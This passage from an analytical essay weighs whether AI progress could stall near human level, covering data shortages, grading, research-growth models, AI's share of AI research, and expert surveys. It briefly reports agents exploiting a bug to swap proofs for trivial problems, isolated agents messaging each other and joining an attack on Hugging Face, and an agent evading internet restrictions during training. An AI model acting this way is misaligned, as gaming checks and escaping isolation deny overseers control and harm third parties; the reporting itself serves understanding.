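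This shortage depends on how much people have written and how efficiently models learn from it, not directly on human-level ability, so it could have arrived when models were far less able. It does, however, make progress harder beyond expert level. While a model is behind the experts, their books and papers provide good examples with little extra work. Once it passes them, someone has to produce each example and check whether it is right. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 10,000 instead of one in 100, each correct solution takes 100 times as much computing. The same effort could therefore suddenly start to improve ability much less, but this would happen around the level of experts, not of a typical adult.

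Models can write unlimited text, but they cannot simply learn from all of it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before, and found that the text deteriorated. By the ninth model, a passage about medieval architecture had become a list of jackrabbits. Rare facts disappear first. If one sentence in 100 mentions a fact, a random sample of 100 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of omitting it, and a model trained on that sample cannot then learn it.

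The experiment replaced human text with machine text, which developers don't need to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that year that models did not deteriorate in this way if researchers added the new text to the original data. Genewein and colleagues also expect better results if a model spends more computing on each answer and the next model learns only from the best answers, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. This method depends on being able to tell which answers are best. They conclude that the shortage will probably slow progress but not stop it.

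### Grading work beyond human ability

A program can grade a chess game or a formal proof. Most work has no such test, and *SARL* (2026) calls the resulting dependence on checkable tasks a "bottleneck of verifiability". Human graders reward what looks right to them. When they can't spot the mistakes, a model may learn to be convincing instead of correct. Imitation could then limit the model indirectly, through its graders' judgement.

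That limit would still be higher than the level at which people can do the work. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and anyone can see who won a game of chess. Judges can also get help. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right about 60 per cent of the time without help and 88 per cent after two AI models argued for opposite answers. However, the judges lacked information the models had, which might be easier to overcome than a lack of ability.

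A learner can also outperform the person or model that teaches it. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023 by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, roughly as capable as GPT-2. With some changes to the training, GPT-4 performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so it had not simply copied its teacher's mistakes. The method worked much less well for judging chatbot answers, a task closer to the work that people find hard to grade.

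Automatic grading can also fail, because a model may raise its score by exploiting a fault in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers, but they had no way to stop the cheating. The cheating would have raised scores without any improvement in mathematical ability.

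When neither people nor programs can judge an answer, developers can wait to see its consequences. This can work even for answers far beyond human ability, but it is often slow. Developers can check a weather forecast within days, but testing a new drug takes years of trials. They may never be able to check a plan for reforming a school system, because nobody can see what would have happened without it. Machines are therefore likely to surpass experts sooner in mathematics and programming than in medicine or public policy, even if work in medicine and policy is no harder.

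## Whether AI research gets harder once AI matches its makers

AI research consists largely of programming and computer experiments, so machines can check much of their own work. Once AI systems do this research as well as the people who build them, they can supply more of it, but each further gain may also take more research than the last. Progress speeds up if the supply of research grows faster than the amount needed for each gain. Otherwise, progress could slow near human level even though nothing in physics or in the training data stops it.

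### The proportionality thesis

Under Chalmers's proportionality thesis, design ability increases in proportion to intelligence, so a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers can design a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself. If this continues, the tenth generation is 2.6 times as intelligent as the original designers, and the fiftieth is 117 times as intelligent.

In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, each gain is half the one before:

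1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × 1.00625 × … ≈ 1.21

The total gain is 15.5 per cent after two generations and 20.6 per cent after five. All later generations together add less than one percentage point. If machines were the only source of progress, progress would stop about a fifth above the level at which they took over.

Gains can also shrink without leading to a limit. If the *n*th generation's gain were 10/*n* per cent (10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on), intelligence would rise without limit, but it would take about 620 generations to double. So it matters how quickly the gains shrink, as well as whether they do.

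Chalmers's evidence for the thesis was his comparison of Alan Turing with an average person. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that the comparison comes from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, because many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing intelligent systems. Both objections seem right, which leaves the thesis without support but doesn't show that it is false.

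### A model of the two forces

Economists have a standard model of research, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it needs to reach a given ability. If *S* doubles, half the computing is enough. Let *R* be research effort and *c* a constant. Then

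growth rate of *S* = *c* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is probably below 1, because people working on the same problems at once often duplicate each other's work. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, software that is four times as good improves half as fast for the same effort.

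Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as good lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *S*. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λ−β), so it rises as the software improves if λ/β is above 1 and falls if λ/β is below 1. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The table below assumes that λ is 0.5 and that, when AI reached human level and took over the research, software was improving fast enough to double in a year.

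| β above human level | λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 11.0 months | 9.3 months | 7.8 months | 2.3 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 14.3 months | 20.3 months | 28.7 months | 27 years |

In the first row, the doubling times shrink so fast that software would become infinitely good in less than six years. That is impossible, so some limit would have to end the acceleration before then.

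The last row shows the effect of a rise in β at human level. Ten doublings would take ten years if β stayed at 0.5, but 89 years if it rose to 1. Progress would still continue past human level, and the first doubling would take only about two months longer. Forecasters might need several years of data to notice the change.

A sharper plateau would be obvious sooner. With λ = 1, the formula makes *S* proportional to total research effort to the power 1/β. If software quality stands for ability, then in the earlier example, where *a* falls from 0.5 to 0.1 at human level, β rises from 2 to 10. With AI doing all the research on fixed hardware, each doubling of *S* would then take 512 times as long as the one before, instead of twice as long.

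The model is simple and may understate what AI adds. Better software can make each AI researcher smarter as well as cheaper to run, in which case *R* rises faster than *S*.

### What earlier research has cost

In 2020 the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much harder ideas had become to find in several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

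Thorstad uses this result as evidence that AI research will run into the same difficulty, and he adds other examples. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but less than one by the 2000s. Rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

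The figures for chips are less discouraging in the growth model. For *S* to grow at a steady rate, *R*^λ has to grow as fast as *S*^β, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, which gives a λ/β of about 5. Ideas did get harder to find, but a technology that could do its own research with these returns would have improved at an accelerating rate.

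Chips couldn't do their own research, so doubling the transistors on a chip did not double the number of chip designers. The ratio of 5 therefore can't be carried over to AI. But it does show that progress can accelerate even as research requires much more effort, if the technology does the research.

For AI software, Cunningham and colleagues put λ/β at about 1, the dividing line. They assume that algorithms became three times as efficient each year while research effort also tripled. But estimates of the yearly gain run from 2.5-fold, for the initial training of the largest models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. If research effort still tripled, λ/β could be from 0.8 to 2.1. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argued from the empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

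These estimates come mostly from years in which people did nearly all the research. They describe returns while AI was below human level, so they cannot show whether β rises once AI matches its makers.

### Whether experiments need more hardware

AI research needs researchers and computers to run their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and only 10 per cent into the final training of its models. If AI can supply unlimited labour but not more computers, a shortage of computers may limit research.

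How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose a laboratory starts with one unit of labour, *L*, and one unit of experimental computing, *E*, and AI then multiplies its labour by 100 without adding any computing.

| How well labour can replace computing | Research effort | Result with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | (*L* + *E*)/2 | 50.5 |
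| Fairly well | √(*L* × *E*) | 10 |
| Badly | 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*) | 1.98 |
| Not at all | The smaller of *L* and *E* | 1 |

In the third case, research effort can never more than double, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing at leading AI companies to try to find out which case is closest to reality. In their basic calculation, labour replaced computing quite easily, but it hardly did so at all when they allowed for experiments growing because ideas must be tested on models close in size to the newest ones. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

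Much of the dispute is therefore about whether small experiments are good enough for testing ideas. Better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more of them, but this helps less if ideas have to be tested at full size. Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported in 2025 that algorithms for initial training had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore depend on ever larger computers.

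Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which ability equals hardware multiplied by the smaller of software and hardware. With hardware at 100, improving the software from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but improving it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the hardware grows. They also suggest a less worrying explanation for Gundlach's result. Researchers may have looked for methods that suit large computers because they expected to have such computers.

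A shortage of computing is the possible cause of a research slowdown most clearly connected to human level. While people do the research, skilled labour is scarce and more of it helps. Once AI can replace its makers, labour becomes plentiful and computing becomes scarce, so extra AI researchers might add very little. This hardware limit would restrict how much progress speeds up, but progress would fall below its old pace only if hardware also grew more slowly or ideas got harder to find.

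More capable AI can also earn more money, which buys computers that help to build better AI. A 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson and colleagues extended the growth model to several technologies that improve one another in this way. Loops that are too weak to speed up growth separately can do so together. If software research returned 0.7 of each gain as a further gain and investment in hardware returned another 0.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. The investment loop is slower, though, because it requires building chip factories and power stations.

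Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* warns that data could also run short, because AI can produce its own checked examples in mathematics but not in most subjects. The forum essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* goes further and argues that no system can get good at solving problems without a source of those problems, which only slow work in the real world can provide. Go programs are a counterexample, since they got all their practice by playing themselves. The argument is more convincing for management or medicine, where AI might stay behind experts even if AI research were fully automated.

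### Chollet's and Thorstad's objections

François Chollet, the AI researcher who later devised the first ARC test, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in 2017. He argued that a mind's abilities depend on its surroundings as much as on its brain. People rely on language, tools and other people's discoveries, and those with extremely high IQs rarely achieve anything extraordinary. None of the billions of people who have lived has single-handedly designed a mind more intelligent than their own. In his view, such a mind would be the work of civilisation as a whole, so improving one machine's "brain" should not set off an intelligence explosion.

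Chollet is probably right that an isolated machine would achieve little, but an AI system at a research company can use the same papers, programs and computers as the people around it. The relevant question is whether AI can replace those people within existing civilisation, and the failure of lone geniuses to build minds is not much evidence about that.

He also pointed out that science already improves itself, because discoveries provide better instruments and methods for later ones. Yet in his view science advances at a roughly constant pace, even though the number of scientists and their budgets have grown exponentially. This is good evidence that β is above zero, but weaker evidence about what AI research would do. A discovery in physics doesn't create more physicists, so governments and universities had to train and pay them. If AI does the research, an improvement in AI directly increases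 the amount of research.

Thorstad argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are soon gone and the remaining ones take longer to catch. He argues that better researchers cannot change this, because the difficulty lies in the problem rather than in whoever works on it. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

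He adds that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in an algorithm become instantaneous and the rest stay as they are, the algorithm runs at most ten times as fast. He also cites Thompson and colleagues on the diminishing returns to computing power. He warns against projecting past acceleration into the future, and gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population, which fitted the data of its time but predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.

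These are good reasons to distrust the first row of the table of doubling times. Thorstad is also right to criticise a model of Nick Bostrom's in which improving AI gets no harder as AI improves. That assumption sets β to zero in the growth model, and the 18-fold rise in the research effort needed to sustain Moore's law suggests that β is above zero. But progress still speeds up whenever β is smaller than λ, because each advance then speeds up research by more than the added difficulty slows it down.

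Thorstad's arguments are about ordinary diminishing returns, which would have their strongest effect far above human level, and none of them suggests a plateau at human level. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may get close to human intelligence. He also allows that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

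### How much AI contributes to AI research

Most figures on AI's part in AI research come from the companies that build it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's role. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Ramez Naam notes that the company's graph shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completing none autonomously.

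In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next with those of its researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Claude models released in 2025 were about equal to the researchers, doing better half the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. If the comparison was fair, Claude kept improving at this task after it matched its makers, though choosing the next step is only one part of research.

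Figures from OpenAI are less impressive. Naam reports that, without human help, its models completed 86 per cent of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks they could complete 80 per cent of the time would also have taken a person about 15 minutes, and that length had hardly changed in the first seven months of 2026. He expects a comparable model to manage about four hours on METR's programming tasks. Naam recognises that the two sets of tasks are different. OpenAI's staff may also have given their models harder work as they improved, which would hide progress.

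Another test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times as fast. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took a person about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 to spend, then tried to improve an already highly optimised version and made only small contributions.

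Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI contributes enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or computing. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which a 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If λ/β is 1, a 15 per cent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient, which adds roughly one point. So the loop sustains itself if one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 per cent.

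To see whether it does, they compared two Claude models 16 points apart. When the earlier one came out in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made programmers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. The researchers think the survey answers were very likely too high, and programming is only part of research. They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

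That conclusion depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. The table keeps their other assumptions and changes only this one.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Implied λ/β | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (initial training of the largest models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 13% |
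| 10-fold (whole process, estimate from 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

A contribution of 9 per cent is too small in the first three rows but large enough in the last. In a METR note from July 2026, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Whether progress has already sped up

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for when AI doubles the company's pace of progress. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company reported in August 2026 that its models had not reached that threshold. Anthropic then let METR spend 11 weeks examining its internal data and interviewing its staff.

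METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (reported in the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

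Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several reasons for caution, most of which METR gave itself. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in other tasks, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR put the true speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Anthropic also removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

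The result also relies on models that nobody outside the company can test. Anthropic's estimate had been 1.7 before METR added newer, unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. That reading fits the steady rise of the public Epoch index.

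Anthropic changed its position five days after METR's report. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. In a document dated the day before, it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

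Even if AI really did double the pace of progress, it might still be unable to sustain the acceleration alone. Suppose each gain in software lets AI do enough research to produce a further gain half as large. The gains add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, so AI eventually doubles the progress that staff and hardware would bring on their own. Progress would still slow down if staff and hardware stopped growing.

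The loop at Anthropic may be somewhat stronger than this. If growing hardware supplied half of the earlier progress and its contribution has not sped up, algorithms must now be improving about 2.8 times as fast as before for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast. A loop that returned 64 per cent of each gain would eventually have that effect. Naam estimated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which implies that it returns only 10 to 20 per cent of each gain. That would speed up algorithmic progress by only 11 to 25 per cent. Either his estimate was too low, or METR's index overstates the change, or much of the acceleration had another cause.

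None of this directly shows whether ideas became harder to find as AI came to match its makers, because the pace of progress also depends on research effort. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said in October that it made them about 12 times as productive. With λ = 0.5, a 12-fold increase in effort should make algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast, which is more than 2.8. Ideas may have become harder to find, or hardware may have held researchers back, but it is just as possible that the staff exaggerated. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, and in a May 2026 review it had already criticised Anthropic's reliance on a similar survey.

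Spending measures difficulty more directly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes an analysis by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This pattern fits ordinary diminishing returns. For progress to plateau at human level, the cost would have to start rising much faster as AI took over the work. METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about such obstacles several times during the assessment and had little confidence in that conclusion.

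## What a plateau would change in forecasts of AI

If individual AI systems stopped improving near human level, companies could still run more copies of them, faster and at a lower cost per copy. Forecasters would then have to work out what many human-level systems could do together, and whether such a group counts as a superintelligence.

### Copies, speed and cost

A language model can already read several books in seconds. Its developer can copy it exactly, including whatever it has stored from earlier work, and start or stop copies as needed. Genewein and colleagues list these among the advantages that grow with computing power. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a GPT-4-era essay, adds that human teams sometimes have to wait for the only member who knows part of the project, whereas a team of AI systems could copy that member.

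Copies can also pool what they learn. Training adjusts a model in many small steps, and developers can average the steps that many copies work out separately. If 1,000 copies each practised for a day, one model could in principle gain 1,000 days of practice. Pooling has limits, because a record of someone else's decisions may not be enough to learn how to act. For example, a model that learned from hospital records might wrongly conclude that a strong drug kills patients if doctors had given it only to the sickest.

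Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if recent trends continue. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. Most of that fall comes from better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving when AI systems stopped becoming more capable, and only hardware got better, at 1.5-fold a year, the job would still cost about $17 million after ten years. The effects of a plateau therefore depend heavily on whether researchers could keep making algorithms more efficient after capabilities stopped improving.

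The number of copies could grow even faster than the cost falls, because companies are also buying more hardware. Genewein and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's estimate of about 25-fold growth a year. At that rate, a company that could run 1,000 copies now could run more than 15 million in three years.

### Ten thousand copies on one project

Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, partly because of what groups of AI systems could do. They accept that a single system might stall there, for example because of the abstraction barrier, but think groups could still go far beyond it. They define a superintelligence as a system that, on virtually every task, outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It also has to finish in about a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited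 to 2010 technology so that they can't build a superintelligence and ask it for the answer.

Suppose a project would take one expert 200 years. Any number of helpers could share 190 years of the work, but the other ten years consist of steps that each depend on the result of the one before. A team of 10,000 experts would need ten years and one week, which is only about 20 times faster than one expert. Thorstad described this kind of bottleneck. Ten thousand AI copies with the same ability and speed would take just as long, and ten times as many would save less than a week.

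The copies have to be faster to finish in a tenth of the time. If each worked ten times as fast, the project would take one year, 200 times faster than one expert, but only if experiments sped up too. The last column below assumes that five of the ten undivided years are spent waiting for experiments that can't be sped up.

| Who does the work | Time if everything speeds up | Time if five years are experiments |
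|---|---|---|
| 10,000 experts, or 10,000 copies at human speed | 10 years | 10 years |
| 100,000 copies at human speed | 10 years | 10 years |
| 10,000 copies, ten times as fast | 1 year | 5.5 years |
| 10,000 copies, a hundred times as fast | 5 weeks | 5.1 years |

A group of fast, expert-level copies could meet the definition in mathematics and much of programming, but would probably fail in fields such as medicine, where experiments take a long time. Since the definition covers virtually all tasks, failing in several large fields would disqualify the group. It could still transform the fields where it succeeded.

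The example also assumes that each copy is as good as an expert. If systems stalled at the level of a typical adult, the group would have to do work that none of its members could do alone. Ordinary workers can manage many parts of an expert's job, but someone has to find a good way to divide it up. Second Thoughts describes a programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each, so the project takes four times as long. On a hard enough task, the programmer never finishes. The case for superintelligent groups is therefore much stronger if the plateau is near the level of the best experts than if it is at the level of a typical adult.

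### Whether copies reason better together

In 1999 Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who chose their moves by vote with advice from several strong young players. He won but found it very hard work. A large group can play much better than its average member and still lose to one exceptional person.

The benefit of running extra copies of an AI depends largely on whether anything can pick out the right answer. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues had a language model try to fix faults in real software, using tests to show which fixes worked. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the faults with one attempt at each, and 56 per cent with at least one of 250 attempts. On mathematics problems where no program checked the answers, voting and similar methods of choosing an answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts, even though correct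 answers kept appearing among the incorrect ones.

Those copies worked separately. In December 2025 Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with teams whose members could communicate. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 per cent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. The agents spent much of their effort on coordination and could do little of the task in parallel. These results fit the example of the 200-year project, although teams of more capable models may coordinate better.

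Human groups also benefit from variety, because people know different things and make different mistakes. Suppose 101 advisers each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, it will be right only 60 per cent of the time. Copies of one model are closer to the second case, though different instructions and information can make them differ. Genewein and colleagues think today's AI groups gain mostly from working in parallel, with little real specialisation, and they regard how much such a group can gain as an open question.

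There is evidence that copies of an AI can organise themselves in large groups without being told to. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other during a test, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident does not show that the group reasoned better than its best member.

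### Faster or more intelligent

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter argues that minds can become much faster without becoming more intelligent. He imagines a society of simulated minds. If a faster computer speeds up the minds and their simulated surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice no difference, except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to add more minds, each mind's intelligence is still limited by its own share of that power. The society may produce inventions faster, and as a whole it may become more intelligent than its members, as an ant colony seems to be. But Hutter sees no clear connection between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

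Speeding up a mind while its surroundings stay the same brings some benefit, because the mind can think for longer before it has to act. But it also receives less new information per hour of thought, so Hutter suspects that the benefit eventually runs out. How soon depends on the task. Chess programs have kept improving with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues report that today's language models level off fairly quickly when given more computation per answer.

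Hutter also considers what would happen if intelligence had an upper limit and people were already close to it. Outsiders could then record what the machines did, play it back in slow motion and understand it. He doubts that people are close to such a limit but can't rule it out. The same idea suggests a rough test for a plateau. If AI had gained only speed, a patient person should be able to follow its reasoning one step at a time. The test isn't conclusive, because a person may be unable to follow a very long argument even if every step is easy.

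Because of this distinction, two forecasters can agree about what will happen and still disagree about whether superintelligence will arrive. Chalmers doesn't count a machine as more intelligent merely because it runs faster, so he wouldn't call any one of a million fast human-level copies superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues use a definition that might include the million copies as a group.

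### Surveys of the interval

In several surveys, AI researchers have estimated how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* reports one that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013. The 170 respondents were to assume that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate the chance that, within two years of that point and within 30, a machine would exist that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The median answers were 10 per cent for two years and 75 per cent for 30. Among the most cited AI researchers, the medians were 5 and 50 per cent. Among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence, who may be unusually optimistic about it, they were 15 and 90 per cent.

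AI Impacts has put a similar question to researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It defines high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents estimate the chance that, within two or 30 years of that point, machines will be vastly better than people at all professions, meaning "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the medians.

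| Survey year | Answers to the two-year question | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 30 years | Year by which high-level machine intelligence is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 213 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2059 |
| 2023 | 281 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

The answers within each survey varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the middle half of the 2016 estimates for two years ranged from 1 to 25 per cent. Still, the medians hardly moved between 2022 and 2023, while researchers' forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between those surveys and seems to have convinced many researchers that AI would match people sooner, but not that it would then surpass them faster.

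A plateau would affect the two surveys differently. Müller and Bostrom's interval starts when machines match a typical person, so a plateau at human level would fall inside it. AI Impacts' interval starts only when machines beat every worker at every task. A plateau at the level of a typical adult would come before that point, so it would delay the start of the interval without necessarily lengthening it. The phrase "vastly cheaper" is a further problem. If AI matched the best workers at everything, stalled there, and then became a thousand times cheaper, a respondent could fairly say that machines had become vastly better than people, even though they were no more capable.

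Suppose a forecaster gives Müller and Bostrom's median answers, a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within 30 years of human-level AI and a 10 per cent chance within two, and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a plateau. If the forecaster puts the chances with a plateau at 15 per cent and zero, the chances without one must be 90 and 12.5 per cent. Evidence that ruled out a plateau would therefore raise the 30-year forecast from 75 to 90 per cent, while evidence that confirmed one would cut it to 15 per cent. Ruling out a plateau would hardly change the two-year forecast, because superintelligence within two years would require rapid acceleration, which the absence of a plateau doesn't guarantee.

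### How far to trust these forecasts

AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), about 10 per cent of those invited replied, giving 1,580 usable responses, and the date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier again, to 2042. But respondents who estimated when every occupation could be automated gave a date of 2098. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so wording alone may account for much of the 56-year difference, though the survey's organisers don't fully understand why it is so large. Answers about the interval between reaching and exceeding human-level intelligence could be just as sensitive to wording.

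Some expert forecasts may also have been too cautious. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI no more than a 30 per cent chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. One of those problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Genewein and colleagues mention a 2026 proof from OpenAI for the version in which an external force acts on the fluid, though it is uncertain whether mathematicians outside OpenAI have confirmed it.

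For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities in August and September 2025. The interviewees' predictions were similar up to the point where AI could develop AI by itself, then diverged. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers, who know more about the newest systems but also have more reason to believe in them.

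The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a model instead of a survey. One of the model's main quantities is research judgement, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The group measures this skill in units of the gap between the median researcher at a leading AI company and the best one. It calls an AI a superintelligent researcher once the AI leads the best person by twice that gap. The group therefore assumes that research skill extends at least that far beyond the best people and that AI can improve enough to reach that level.

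An invented example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose AI research at today's pace would take a year to raise an AI from the median researcher's level to the best researcher's. Two more gaps of the same size would take another two years, or about two and a half months if AI made research ten times as fast. If each of those two gaps took ten times as much work as the first, they would take two years even with AI's help. If the plateau were instead at the level of a typical adult, AI would have trouble even reaching the median researcher's level, and the rapid phase of the forecast might never begin. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, considers the group's work some of the best on the subject but notes that even its members have little confidence in the result.

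### Telling a plateau from other slowdowns

AI progress could slow for reasons unrelated to how hard it is to exceed human intelligence. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access during training, the company paused further training and other work in which its most capable models used tools. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. A chart of model releases by date would show a slowdown in such a period even if better models were no harder to build.

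A shortage of computing power could have a similar effect. Alexander expects one around 2028, and separately suggests that AI may find it harder to improve at the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. If both happened at once, forecasters could not tell from the dates of new models which was responsible for the slowdown.

The solution is to compare ability with effort instead of with time. The example below uses the earlier formula, in which ability equals cumulative effort raised to a power *a*. Normally *a* is 0.5 and effort grows tenfold a year. Each row starts at human level and covers two years.

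| What happens | Growth in effort | Growth in ability | Growth in ability expected from that effort if *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 100-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| All work stops for six months | 32-fold | 5.6-fold | 5.6-fold |
| A chip or power shortage limits growth in effort to twofold a year | 4-fold | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| Plateau: *a* falls to 0.1 | 100-fold | 1.6-fold | 10-fold |

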